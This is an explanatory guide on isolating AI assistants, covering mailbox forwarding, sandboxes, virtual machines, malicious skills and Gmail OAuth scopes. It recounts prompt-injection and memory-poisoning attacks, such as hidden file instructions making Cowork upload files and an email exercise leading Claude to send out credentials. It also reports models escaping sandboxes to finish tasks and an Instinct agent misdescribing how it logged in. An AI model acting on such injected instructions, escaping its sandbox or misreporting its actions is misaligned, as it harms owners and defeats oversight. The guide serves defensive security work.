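Attackers have exploited this link between addresses and accounts. The Decoder describes how they took over high-profile Instagram accounts by persuading Meta's AI support assistant to change the email address on file, so that the confirmation code and reset link went to them. An attacker who can manipulate an assistant that reads the owner's mailbox doesn't need to change the address, because the link arrives where the assistant can read it. Willison illustrates the trifecta with an email that asks an assistant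 to forward its user's password-reset messages to a stranger and then delete them from the inbox. Deleting them hides the warning the owner would otherwise see.

A second proof of identity that doesn't arrive by email, such as a code from an app on the owner's phone, protects the accounts that require one. Many services don't require one, and some send the code by email, where an attacker who controls the assistant reading the inbox can get it.

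An assistant may also use these messages for its owner's errands. Captain Compliance's *Instinct's AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox* points out that an agent that can complete a booking by fetching a one-time code from Gmail can also read everything else in the inbox. In September 2026, Business Insider reported a case in which an Instinct agent took a login code from a connected Gmail account and then misdescribed how it had got in. The mail service handled fetching the code like any other permitted read. An owner who connects a mailbox so that an assistant can find appointments may not realise that this also lets it log in elsewhere, and the assistant's own explanation may not reveal it. Muse's rule of ignoring codes and reset links in connected mail addresses this problem only if the filter recognises them all, so it is safer to keep these messages from reaching the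 assistant.

### A mailbox assistant with wide and narrow access

In the earlier example of the assistant that arranges the plumber's visit, the owner's mailbox holds 20,000 messages and receives password resets for 80 services. These figures and the ones that follow are illustrative.

In the wide version, the assistant uses the owner's login. In the narrow version, it has its own email address, and a rule forwards it 30 chosen messages a week from the owner's mailbox, including those from tradespeople, the dentist and the school. After four weeks the assistant has 120 messages, or 0.6 per cent of the mailbox, and no password-reset emails. It can see when the owner is busy but not why, and it adds events to a separate calendar. It can send its drafts only to the owner.

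| Step | Wide version | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|
| Data it can read | 20,000 messages, every new one, and the full calendar | 120 messages after four weeks, and the owner's busy times |
| Actions it can take | Read, send, delete, set up forwarding, change any event | Add events to one calendar, send drafts to the owner |
| Whose text it reads | Anyone who knows the owner's address | Chosen senders, and anyone who learns the assistant's address |
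| Worst completed outcome | An attacker copies the mailbox and takes over many of the 80 accounts | A false appointment, or a misleading draft that the owner then sends |
| Can the owner undo it? | Some accounts may be recoverable, but the copied mail is gone for good | Yes for the appointment, and for the draft until the owner sends it |

The percentage is a poor measure of sensitivity, because one letter from a hospital may matter more than a thousand newsletters, but it does limit how much the owner could lose by accident. The percentage also grows if the assistant keeps everything it receives, which would amount to 1,560 messages after a year. Deleting each message after four weeks holds the number at about 120.

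The owner's forwarding rule determines whether password reset emails reach the assistant. A rule that forwards everything except messages containing "password reset" will eventually let one through, because services word these messages in many ways. A rule that forwards only what the owner lists is safer, although an airline may send both itineraries and login codes from the same address. For such senders, the owner can also match the subject line or forward messages by hand.

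The narrow version still reads text from strangers. The plumber's email may contain hidden instructions, and the assistant may follow them. But it can't send the other 119 messages to anyone, provided it can't invite guests to its events or open web pages. This is acceptable by Willison's test. Under a strict reading of Meta's rule, each calendar entry would need the owner's approval, because the assistant reads untrusted text, holds some private data and changes the calendar. Most owners could reasonably skip that approval, since a false appointment is easy to spot and delete. They should check drafts carefully before sending them, though, because a draft that quotes an unrelated message or confirms a changed bank account number does harm once it is sent.

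Two companies now offer something similar. Gemini users in the United States can forward emails and PDFs to a Gemini address to start tasks, such as turning bills and bookings into calendar entries, according to Touil (2026) in *Gemini Takes Tasks by Email*. Instinct can also have its own address, according to Cadena 3's *Instinct, el asistente de IA viral, ahora cuenta con su propio correo*. A user who wants to return a purchase forwards the order confirmation, and the assistant deals with the seller. This keeps the rest of the mailbox out of the task, but some of the narrow version's limits don't apply. Instinct can use its address to write to businesses and open accounts, and it acts on its own in most cases, so it can still make commitments or pass on the contents of a forwarded message.

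The narrow version can do much less. It can't look up what the plumber charged two years ago, or notice an urgent message from someone the owner forgot to put on the list of senders. It can't tidy the inbox, unsubscribe from newsletters or finish a booking that requires an emailed code. If a conversation began before forwarding was set up, the assistant sees only the later messages. The owner also has to maintain the list, and some owners will get tired of that and connect the whole mailbox.

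### Official caution and satisfied users

The six agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Their advice is for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, but the Australian centre gives individuals much the same advice. Taken literally, this advice rules out any assistant connected to a person's main mailbox. The narrow version comes close to complying if the owner leaves medical and financial senders off the list.

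The agencies' scenario of the purchasing agent, which an attacker exploits through a minor tool, also shows how permissions accumulate when nobody reviews them. To reduce friction, the organisation grants the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output and trust its actions without checking. The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. But households make the same mistake when they connect an account for one errand and leave it connected, or add a tool without asking what that tool can now reach through the assistant.

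Many users think wide access is worth it. Benning says Instinct works perfectly 90 per cent of the time, and she uses it to shop, book flights and order rides. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) let an agent manage email and track flights and found it extremely useful, but worried about privacy. The Hindustan Times technology column *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* reminds readers who stop using an agent to wipe its memory as well as disconnect their accounts. The columnist connected email to test the products, and had a Dot cancel some subscriptions. It opened the right pages and waited for the columnist to press the final button. That division of labour makes sense, but it relied on the Dot following an instruction, and Hatch ignored a similar one.

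Such reports are good evidence that the assistants save time but weak evidence about security, because someone who will lose an account once in five years will most likely have no trouble in the first month. A 90 per cent success rate may be fine for restaurant reservations, where a failure typically means a phone call or a fee, but it would be far too low for bank transfers. Adults can accept the risk to their own data, but they still have reason for caution because their mailboxes also hold letters from friends, relatives and colleagues who never agreed to that risk.

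The entrepreneur who had Muse search his Gmail for receipts got a useful list of subscriptions to cancel, which the narrow version couldn't have produced. He could have got most of that benefit by spending a few minutes searching for receipts himself and forwarding them in one batch, and the assistant would never have seen the rest of his mail.

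## Choosing the machine the assistant runs on

If an assistant runs on its owner's laptop, it may be able to read all 20,000 messages in the owner's mailbox even if only 30 a week are forwarded to it, because many mail programs keep a copy of the mailbox on the disk. The forwarding rule limits only what the assistant receives by email. Its access to other files, saved logins and networks depends on the machine it runs on.

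The table lists seven places to run an assistant, ordered roughly by how separate they are from the owner's files. In all of them, the assistant can use any online accounts the owner connects.

| Where it runs | What separates it from the owner's files | What it can still reach | Cost and effort | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's own login | Only the assistant's own permission prompts | Files, saved logins, open browser sessions | None | Someone who watches each step and has little on the computer to lose |
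| A second account on the same computer | File permissions | Shared folders, and private ones with loose permissions | Free, little effort | Someone trying out an assistant on a computer without sensitive files |
| An operating-system sandbox | Rules the system applies to a running program | Listed folders and addresses, and often any file it only wants to read | Free, little effort | Programmers who work alongside the assistant |
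| A container | Its own files and processes, but a shared kernel | Folders the owner shares with it, and the network unless blocked | Usually free, medium to high effort | Technical users who leave it to work alone on one project |
| A virtual machine | Its own kernel on simulated hardware | Shared folders, and the network unless blocked | Often free, high effort, slower computer | Technical users who want to run OpenClaw on a computer they already own |
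| A separate device | Separate hardware | Anything copied or synced to it, and perhaps the home network | The price of a computer, plus upkeep | People who want an assistant of their own that is always on |
| The provider's cloud | A virtual machine in a data centre | Anything the owner uploads or connects | A subscription, almost no setup | Most people without technical skills |

### Why one computer account is hard to divide

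Desktop operating systems protect each user's files from other users, but do much less to isolate programs run by the same user. Sophie Alpert's *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop* (2025) gives this as the main objection to running an assistant under one's own login. Alpert, a software developer, would like to give an AI access to everything on her computer except her password manager, her bank, a file of cloud credentials and some API keys (passwords that programs use), but there is no good way to do that. Programs need the user's permission to record the screen, but an assistant that operates the computer needs that permission and most of the others. Alpert notes that separate user accounts are a real security boundary, but that in practice people do all their work in one.

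A list of files the assistant can't open would be risky even if the system supported it, because the owner could forget a sensitive file, such as a passport scan still in the downloads folder. It is safer to start with no access and add the folders a task needs, just as it is safer to forward mail only from listed senders.

By default, OpenClaw has access to every file its account can open. According to *Case Study* (2026), a guide to OpenClaw from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), this includes the keys and tokens OpenClaw stores for its own use, so an attacker who takes over the assistant gets those as well. The attacker may be able to do this by exploiting a software vulnerability, without tricking the model. By late April 2026, the OpenCVE database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, over ten of them critical, though the developers have since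 fixed many.

Alpert sees virtual machines, particularly in the cloud, and web browsers as promising alternatives. A browser already keeps each site's login data away from other sites, and it could let people choose which sites an assistant may use. She thinks only a browser's maker could build this properly, and in September 2025 she was still waiting for one to do it.

### A second account and the Mac mini case

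*So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, by the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends running the assistant on a cloud virtual machine or a separate computer. It accepts a second user account without administrator rights, which is free, as the bare minimum.

McEachen & Co.'s *Your AI Agent Has Read Access to Every File on Your Computer* describes an assistant that had its own account on a separate computer but could still read its owner's personal files. The owner installed OpenClaw on a dedicated Mac mini, in an account without administrator rights, to limit the harm a bad instruction could do. OpenClaw's built-in security audit, which checks only OpenClaw's own settings, found only that the firewall was off. But from the assistant's account, the owner could list the files in the personal account on the same Mac. The assistant could read documents, downloads and files from OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud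 storage.

The owner, who claims no expertise in security, never found out why. Recent versions of macOS normally lock the standard folders, but other accounts may still be able to list the home folder that contains them, and folders created by cloud storage don't always get the same protection. One command fixed the problem by closing the whole home folder to every other account. By then OpenClaw had been running with access to the files throughout setup and testing, apparently without harm.

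This is one person's report about one computer, so it doesn't show how common the fault is. An owner can check for it in a minute by logging in as the assistant and trying to open something private before installing anything. Keeping personal files off the machine would have been a simpler protection. It was supposed to hold none, but its owner had put some there. Without them, the loose permissions would have exposed nothing.

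Microsoft is building the second account into Windows. *Experimental Agentic Features* describes an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session in which an assistant uses apps alongside the owner and can normally access only certain folders. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes a developers' kit, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), that extends the idea. One MXC option runs the assistant under its own account, away from the owner's desktop, clipboard and keyboard, and records the assistant's activity under that account. The first release supports only sessions without a visible desktop, so an assistant that has to click through ordinary apps will need a later version.

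### Sandboxes built into current assistants

A sandbox can restrict an assistant even inside the owner's account. The operating system applies the rules while a program runs, regardless of the model's output. Anthropic argues that the rules must cover both files and the network. If only files are restricted, a hijacked assistant can send out whatever it can still read. Restricting only the network doesn't prevent this, because the assistant can escape the sandbox by changing files on the computer and then use the network.

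Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, includes such a sandbox, but Anthropic's documentation says it is off until the user turns it on. Once it is on, the commands Claude runs can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. The list of internet addresses they can contact starts empty, and the user normally has to approve each new one. But by default the commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain credentials.

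The sandbox also covers only those commands. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and helper programs that supply additional tools run with the user's full access. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to stop instead. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, usually after asking the user. If the user has turned off all permission prompts, Claude doesn't ask, and the commands can connect to any address the user hasn't blocked, unless a stricter setting applies. On Windows, the sandbox works only within Microsoft's Linux subsystem.

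For unattended work without prompts, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore tells users to run the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. The runtime, an open-source package still in research preview, extends the same kind of limits to Claude Code's file tools and helpers. It blocks all network access until the user lists the addresses Claude Code needs.

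Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives some evidence of how useful these limits are. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent, since people no longer had to approve commands that could do little harm. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee by email to paste a prepared request into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the request included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, there was little to suggest it was malicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing traffic would have helped. The sandbox's default settings hold up the sending but allow the reading, so a user has to block access to credential files separately.

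Codex, OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Code, had stricter defaults when Alpert wrote about it in September 2025. It ran commands in a sandbox, where they had no network access and couldn't write outside the project folder. Such defaults change often, so the current settings are worth checking. In June 2026 an OpenAI engineer said in Microsoft's announcement that the two companies were exploring how to run code generated by Codex inside MXC. OpenAI's Dots, which run in the cloud, avoid the problem unless the user connects a device.

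### Containers and virtual machines

Every computer has a kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to memory, disks and networks. A container gives a program its own set of files and its own list of running programs, but it uses the host computer's kernel, so an attacker who finds a flaw in that kernel can break out of the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor separates that kernel from the hardware. An attacker usually has to defeat the hypervisor too to reach the host.

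For these reasons, *Using OpenClaw Without Getting Hacked*, by the security software company DefectDojo, rejects ordinary Docker containers for OpenClaw. It recommends a virtual machine, so that if the assistant is tricked into deleting everything, it erases only a virtual disk. IMDA also warns that basic containers and virtual machines may not provide enough isolation, but the reason it gives, a shared kernel, applies only to containers.

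Containers are still good enough for some uses. According to Anthropic, when Claude writes and runs code in the claude.ai chat service, the code runs in a container on Anthropic's servers. That container uses gVisor, extra software that handles most of the program's requests before they reach the host's kernel, and it disappears after the session. The server has none of the user's files unless the user uploads them. A home user who shares a documents folder with a standard container exposes those files without the protection of gVisor.

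Strong isolation matters even when nobody is attacking the assistant. Anthropic reports that its models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task. Microsoft cites research on language models' growing ability to escape as a reason for its planned micro-VMs, small virtual machines that start faster and use fewer resources than full ones. Some micro-VM products are already available. Anthropic mentions Docker Sandboxes, which is free and can run Claude Code in a micro-VM.

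Virtual machines take more work to set up than containers, and Anthropic rates the effort as high. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant for office work, installed a virtual machine for its users. The machine could access only the folder the user had chosen and a settings folder, and the user's credentials stayed outside it. Cowork offers three levels of access to shared folders: read only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. The third is useful for people who want a document edited but worry about losing it.

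Cowork stopped working entirely whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local helper programs out, so users now have to trust them as much as any other software they install. Companies found that their security monitoring couldn't observe activity inside the virtual machine, because the isolation that contains the assistant also blocks monitoring software.

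Felix Rieseberg, who works on Cowork at Anthropic, says users also disliked the virtual machine's effect on disk space, battery and speed, and disliked that work stopped when they closed the laptop (quoted in Willison, 2026, *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*). The new version runs the virtual machine in Anthropic's cloud, with a separate one for each session, and the desktop app fetches files from the user's computer when the assistant needs them. This makes isolation almost effortless for the user, and it means the desktop app now has to enforce the limit on the assistant's access to local files.

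Neither arrangement protects what the owner shares with the assistant. An outside researcher reported an attack on Cowork to Anthropic in which the virtual machine worked as intended, but hidden instructions in a file in the shared folder led Claude to upload other files from that folder through an address Cowork is allowed to contact.

### A separate device or the provider's cloud

An assistant on a spare computer can reach the owner's main disk only through a network or an account. The spare can be a small desktop costing a few hundred dollars or an old laptop that the owner has erased. Unlike a virtual machine, it doesn't slow down the owner's work, and it can stay on all night. But somebody has to install its updates and keep it running.

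People can easily undo the separation during setup. If they sign in to the new computer with their usual Apple, Google or Microsoft account, it may start downloading their photos, documents and saved passwords. The assistant's computer therefore needs its own account, and cloud storage should stay off unless the task depends on it.

Running the assistant on a separate, clean computer doesn't protect the owner's mailbox if the assistant has the mail login. An attacker who tricks the assistant can reach the same messages and password resets whichever machine it runs on. Thoughtworks says there is "no magic sandbox" that removes this conflict between access and safety, and describes sandboxing as a choice about what the owner is happy for the agent to access and to lose. For mail, the owner makes that choice when granting access to the account.

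Even a separate computer on the household Wi-Fi can usually try to connect to the family's other computers, shared drives, cameras and the router's settings page, some of which may have weak passwords or none. DefectDojo suggests putting an isolated Mac mini on a guest network. Most home routers offer one, and it normally lets devices use the internet without reaching other devices in the house. The owner should test this by trying to open a shared drive from the assistant's computer. A virtual machine on the owner's laptop has the same problem if its network settings let it reach those devices.

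Running OpenClaw on a rented server in a data centre keeps it off the home network, but the owner then has to secure a machine that faces the whole internet. TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs* reports that researchers found more than a million OpenClaw installations exposed to the public internet, and that attackers could directly run their own code on over 100,000 of them. Thoughtworks warns that anyone who can reach OpenClaw's control connection gains every permission the assistant has, so the owner of a rented server must close that connection to outsiders.

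VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access* describes a more temporary arrangement from the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's Moltworker software runs OpenClaw in a micro-VM that disappears when the task ends, along with any files an attacker left on it. But the assistant's saved state goes to separate storage so that it survives restarts, and a malicious instruction in that state would survive too.

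An assistant that runs in its provider's cloud needs much less from its owner. Anthropic's cloud sessions for Claude Code, for example, need no setup beyond a subscription and, for most projects, a connected account on the code-hosting site GitHub. They come with a list of permitted internet addresses and keep the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine. But owners have to trust limits they can't inspect. Simon Willison complained in May 2026 that makers of sandbox products rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the products. He praised Anthropic's account of its own products as an exception. The account includes several of the company's failures, which makes it more useful than a list of features.

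None of these choices changes what the model's provider receives. Anthropic points out that prompts and the files Claude reads go to Anthropic or another model provider with or without a sandbox. An assistant on a home computer still sends the mail it reads to a data centre, unless the model also runs at home.

The provider's cloud is the sensible default for the narrow mailbox assistant, which needs no files from its owner's computer. If the owner prefers OpenClaw, a clean spare computer or a virtual machine without shared folders gives similar protection but requires a weekend's work and regular maintenance.

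### Microsoft's advice on OpenClaw

In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security researchers advised people to treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and called it unsuitable for a standard personal or company computer. OpenClaw can download and run skills, so its owner doesn't know in advance what code will run. It also keeps logins that stay valid between tasks, so any code it runs can act in the owner's accounts.

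OpenClaw's behaviour can change with an email or a newly installed skill, and the guidance says owners should assume that an assistant with access to outside content will eventually process something malicious. It names three consequences: the theft of credentials and data, lasting changes to the assistant's memory, and the takeover of the computer. For most organisations, Microsoft says, the right decision may be not to use OpenClaw at all. Those that go ahead should meet five minimum conditions:

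1. Run OpenClaw only on a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical device that nobody uses for daily work, and treat that environment as disposable.
2. Give it accounts, tokens and data that exist only for its purpose. The data should not be sensitive, and the owner should replace the credentials regularly.
3. Check its saved instructions and memory for rules or trusted sources that nobody meant to add.
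4. Back up its working state so that rebuilding is quick. A backup of the working folder leaves credentials out, while a backup of OpenClaw's whole directory includes them and needs more protection.
5. Reinstall it regularly, and immediately if it behaves strangely.

The third condition is harder to meet than it looks. IMDA describes how an attacker could plant two notes in an assistant's memory at different times, one about gathering financial data in one place and another about copying such collections to an outside backup. Each seems like a reasonable office habit, so an owner who reads the notes one at a time could easily approve both.

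The second condition, like the six agencies' advice, practically rules out a personal mailbox. The narrow mailbox assistant's separate address meets the requirement for dedicated accounts, but most people would call some of the messages it receives sensitive, such as those from the children's school. An owner who goes ahead anyway accepts more risk than Microsoft advises.

Other experts gave similar advice around the same time. Security.NL's *Microsoft*, a news report on the guidance, adds that the Netherlands' data protection authority had urged people not to use OpenClaw and similar assistants on systems with private or confidential data. The security company Sophos, in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, considers OpenClaw an interesting research project that people can run "safely" only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data.

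Microsoft's public position had softened by June 2026. At its Build conference, the company announced that OpenClaw's main components could now run inside MXC, with a companion app to set it up on Windows. "You can totally run OpenClaw inside your company now," said OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, quoted in *Microsoft makes it more secure to run OpenClaw on Windows* (2026). Microsoft has not marked its February guidance as revised, and the new software addresses only part of it. MXC was an early preview that could separate OpenClaw from the rest of a computer, which helps with the first condition, but it doesn't make a mailbox less sensitive or clean a poisoned memory. In May, IMDA's case study, which drew on the experience of Microsoft and others, had advised against installing OpenClaw on a main work or personal device.

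By late April, OpenClaw's maintainers had released more than 100 updates, many with security fixes, but their basic assumption about who gives the assistant orders seems not to have changed. According to the security company Penligent, OpenClaw's own security documentation is written for a personal assistant with one trusted operator. That assumption fits badly with a shared chat channel, where IMDA warns that OpenClaw may accept instructions from anyone. Steinberger's remark is therefore more convincing for an employee with a private assistant than for a department that shares one.

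### Skills run inside the boundary

A skill's code normally runs with the assistant's access. Microsoft says in its guidance that installing a skill is basically installing privileged code. Isolating the machine keeps a malicious skill away from the owner's laptop, but not from the assistant's tokens, memory and forwarded mail.

Microsoft illustrates this with a five-stage scenario that it presents as plausible but does not claim to have observed as a single incident. First, an attacker publishes a malicious skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, perhaps disguised as a utility. Next, a developer or the assistant installs it because it seems relevant to a task. The skill then searches for tokens, saved credentials, transcripts and instruction files that will influence later sessions. The attacker uses the stolen tokens to access ordinary services in the usual way, so the activity looks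 like the assistant's normal work. Finally, the attacker keeps that access by adding a scheduled task, changing the assistant's settings or granting another app access to the account.

A separate machine does not help with the first two stages. It helps with the third because there is less to find on it. It makes little difference at the fourth, since a stolen mail token may work from the attacker's own computer. If the attacker has connected another app to the owner's mail account, that connection exists at the mail service and will remain after the owner erases the assistant's machine.

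Koi Security, a subsidiary of Palo Alto Networks, found 341 malicious skills in the ClawHub registry on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February, according to IMDA. The count may have risen because attackers uploaded more, Koi scanned more skills, or its detection improved. TechTarget says researchers in early 2026 found malicious code in roughly 17 per cent of the registry, but it names neither the researchers nor their method. If that share and Koi's later count described the registry on the same day, ClawHub would have held about 4,850 skills. None of these figures shows how many people installed the malicious skills.

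IMDA says that Trend Micro, another security company, found Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that steals data from Apple computers, in skills that posed as video downloaders, cryptocurrency trackers and tools for Google Workspace. The owner of a mailbox assistant might well search for a Google Workspace tool, since Workspace includes mail and a calendar.

Before choosing any skills, the owner should stop the assistant from installing them on its own. Microsoft notes that a permissive setup may let the assistant do this without asking anyone, and advises treating every installation as a decision to run a stranger's code.

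The safest option is to install no skills. Thoughtworks advises against any skill that isn't strictly necessary and tells users to assume that the skills ecosystem is hostile. An assistant can often read forwarded mail, add calendar entries and draft replies with the tools that come with its harness. The owner loses some convenience but has fewer updates to worry about.

People who do need a skill can pin its version, keeping the exact copy they approved until they choose to replace it. This protects them if the publisher later turns malicious or loses control of the account. It doesn't help if the approved copy was already malicious, and it delays security fixes. Pinning works only for software on the owner's machine. Anthropic points out that a tool on someone else's server can change its behaviour at any time after the user approves it. It also warns that checking a tool's code doesn't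 check the data it brings in. For example, a harmless skill that fetches web pages can still return a malicious page.

Reviewing a skill means reading both its instructions and its code. TechTarget tells companies to look for hidden network calls and to keep a list of skills they have vetted. IMDA suggests comparing the permissions a skill requests with its stated purpose and examining every part that touches files, commands, the network or credentials. A calendar skill that requests access to saved passwords clearly fails that comparison. Spotting subtler problems takes programming experience that most users lack. They could ask an AI model to do the review, but the skill's text may contain instructions aimed at the reviewer, so that model should have no access to their accounts.

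Someone who can't judge a stranger's code may be better off writing their own skill. Many tasks need only a page of plain instructions, covering things such as how to name appointments, how long a dentist's visit usually takes and what to do when two events overlap. The owner then knows where every line came from. This advantage shrinks if the assistant writes the skill with strangers' mail in its context, or if the skill downloads other people's code when it runs. The mailbox assistant would usually need only half a page of instructions and no code, saved in a file it can read but not change.

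## Setting up accounts and protecting credentials

An assistant's power over the owner's online accounts depends on which account it uses and which credentials it holds, regardless of the machine it runs on. The owner first chooses whether to lend it an existing login or give it its own account.

### Lending a login or creating an account

An assistant that has its owner's password, or works in a browser where the owner is already signed in, can do almost everything the website allows the owner to do. Changing the password may not cut the assistant off, because a browser stays signed in through a cookie, a small piece of data that works as a credential. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that accepted a suggestion to copy the cookies from a signed-in browser into its own, though the attempt failed for technical reasons. Both authors work for Okta, which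 sells login and identity software.

If the assistant has its own account, the account starts out empty, and the owner adds to it by sharing a folder or calendar or forwarding messages. The publisher and consultancy Every gives its agent, Claudie, its own email address, and staff share documents and messages with it selectively, as they would with a colleague. They first gave Claudie much wider access to find out what it could do, then cut it back. Nityesh Agarwal, the engineer who maintains Claudie, considers selective sharing the company's most reliable defence, since an agent can't leak data it never received. He also finds it the least flexible, because it is hard to change after setup.

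Claudie's address isn't public, but attackers found it and sent messages posing as the company's chief executive. The agent moved them to spam. Even if it had treated them as real, it couldn't have replied, because a separate program blocks it from sending email. A new address doesn't keep strangers away for long, but it reduces what they can reach. Claudie also has a browser with logged-in sessions, and Every admits that only written instructions stop the agent from using it to post or edit accounts for staff who lack that permission.

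Many services offer a compromise, a token that gives an app limited rights in the owner's account.

| | The owner's login | A token for the owner's account | The assistant's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nearly everything the owner can do | The approved rights, usually across the whole account | What the owner shares, plus whatever strangers send |
| Attribution | Every action looks like the owner's | The service may record the app, but other people see the owner's name | Actions appear under the assistant's name |
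| Revocation | Change the password and end all sessions | Disconnect the app | Stop sharing, or close the account |

A separate account can't do every job. A bank or health portal normally opens accounts only for identified people, and a second account wouldn't contain the first one's records. An assistant with its own email address can't search its owner's old mail, and a dentist may not accept a cancellation from an unfamiliar sender. If the service offers a token with limited rights, the owner can give the assistant that. Otherwise, the assistant can prepare the step and the owner can sign in to finish it, which is slower but avoids handing over a password.

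Setting up the narrow mailbox assistant takes perhaps half an hour. The owner opens a new mail account with a new password and uses their own phone for two-factor authentication and account recovery, so the assistant can't lock them out. The owner then shares the main calendar's busy times with the new account and gives it a second calendar for the assistant's own events. The owner can connect the assistant with a token, so it doesn't need the new account's password.

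### How an OAuth connection works

OAuth is the standard behind most "connect your account" buttons. It lets an app use part of an account without learning the password. Google's documentation describes the sequence, which for an assistant runs as follows:

1. The assistant's developer registers the app with Google and receives a client ID, which identifies the app in later requests.
2. The app opens a Google page in the user's browser and passes along the scopes it wants. A scope is a named set of rights, such as reading mail.
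3. The user signs in on Google's page and sees what the app is asking for. Agreeing to this is called consent. A user may be able to grant some rights and refuse others, in which case the app should switch off the features that depend on the missing ones.
4. Google returns a one-time authorization code, and the app exchanges it for an access token and usually a refresh token.
5. The app attaches the access token to each request. Google accepts the request only if the token's scopes cover it, so a token for the calendar can't open the address book.
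6. When the access token expires, the app uses the refresh token to obtain a new one, without asking the user again.

For programs on the user's own computer, Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* adds a safeguard at the fourth step. The app creates a random secret at the start and must present it with the code, so another program that intercepts the code can't use it.

Google recommends that apps ask for rights when they need them rather than all at once. In its example, an app asks for calendar access only when the user presses a button to add an event. This makes the request easier to judge, but the app usually keeps its access after adding the event. According to *How to Use Google OAuth 2.0 to Access Google APIs*, Google's access tokens expire after an hour, while a refresh token works until the user revokes it. There are a few exceptions. A forum post, *Refresh Token for Project revoked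 after certain period*, quotes an older version of Google's documentation, which says a refresh token can also stop working after six months without use or, if it covers Gmail, when the user changes their password. Other services choose different periods, and *Access Token Lifetime* says access tokens typically last from several hours to a couple of weeks.

### Which Gmail rights an owner can separate

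The consent page can offer only the scopes that the service has defined. The table lists the main ones from Google's Gmail documentation.

| Scope | Reading | Sending | Other rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.labels | No messages | No | See and edit labels |
| gmail.metadata | Headers and labels, but not the body | No | None |
| gmail.readonly | All messages | No | See settings |
| gmail.send | No | Yes | None |
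| gmail.compose | Drafts | Yes | Create, edit and delete drafts |
| gmail.modify | All messages | Yes | Most other actions, but not immediate permanent deletion |
| gmail.settings.basic | No messages | No | Change settings and filters |
| mail.google.com | All messages | Yes | Everything, including immediate permanent deletion |

Gmail has separate permissions for reading and sending mail. An assistant with only gmail.readonly can't send its owner's tax return to anyone through Gmail, though it may have other ways to send data out. An assistant with only gmail.send can send email to anyone as the owner but can't read the inbox.

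An assistant that can save drafts in its owner's Gmail can also send email, because saving a draft requires the gmail.compose scope or a broader one, and all of these permit sending. If the assistant's maker promises that it only writes drafts, the maker's own software has to enforce that promise, because Google would accept a request to send. If the assistant instead shows its drafts in its own app, it needs only gmail.readonly, and the owner can copy a reply into Gmail in a few seconds.

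Google's list also has no scope for one sender, one label or the past month. Granting gmail.readonly on the main account exposes the password-reset messages that open other accounts. An owner who wants the assistant to see only the plumber's messages can forward them to a separate account. Even the metadata scope exposes the assistant to text written by strangers, because headers include subject lines. The closest option to single-task access is a group of scopes for add-ons inside Gmail, which let an add-on view messages while the user is interacting with it, so they don't suit an assistant that works overnight.

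Some connections bypass these distinctions. Google's *Restricted Scopes* requires the full mail.google.com scope for any use of IMAP, SMTP or POP3, the protocols that ordinary mail programs use. An assistant that connects to Gmail through one of these protocols therefore has permission to permanently delete all mail in the account, even if it only needs to read it.

Google sorts its scopes by sensitivity and reviews the apps that request them accordingly. Reading email headers falls in the strictest class, and sending mail falls one class lower. That ranking makes sense for protecting privacy but is a poor guide to what a manipulated assistant could do, since sending one email in the owner's name can do more harm than reading a list of headers.

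The problem extends beyond Google. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and concluded that ordinary scopes are too coarse for tasks people describe in plain language. Permission to send email, for example, doesn't specify the recipient, the permitted content or the task. They propose giving each task an "authorization envelope", a record software can check that lists the permitted operations, recipients and time window. For the plumber errand, it might allow one reply to one address before Thursday.

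### What a stolen token is worth

Suppose a thief copies a credential from the assistant, and the owner notices and revokes it 14 days later. A long-lived token would give the thief access for all 14 days, while an access token that expires after an hour would give at most an hour. But if the thief also took the refresh token, they would again have the full 14 days, because they could use it to get a new access token whenever the old one expired.

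| What the thief copied | Longest possible use |
|---|---|
| A lasting token, such as an API key | 336 hours |
| A one-hour access token | 1 hour |
| An access token and its refresh token | 336 hours |

A thief who steals a refresh token may also need the app's client ID and client secret to use it. This adds little protection when the app runs on the user's computer, because the developer has to include both in the program. Google says it doesn't treat the client secret in such apps as secret.

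People who connect OpenClaw to Google may get a shorter limit without planning to. Kirk and Daly describe a connector written by OpenClaw's creator. To use it, people register their own private app with Google. If they leave the app in Google's "testing" status, its refresh tokens for Gmail expire after seven days. In the example, that would cut the thief's time roughly in half, but the owner would have to reconnect the assistant every week.

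An hour is also long enough for a program to copy all 20,000 messages in the wide version of the mailbox, at fewer than six a second. Short lifetimes help most when someone finds a credential late, in an old log or a lost backup, because a short-lived token will have expired by then, while a lasting key may still work.

### Where secrets leak

A credential can end up in many places besides the one where the owner put it.

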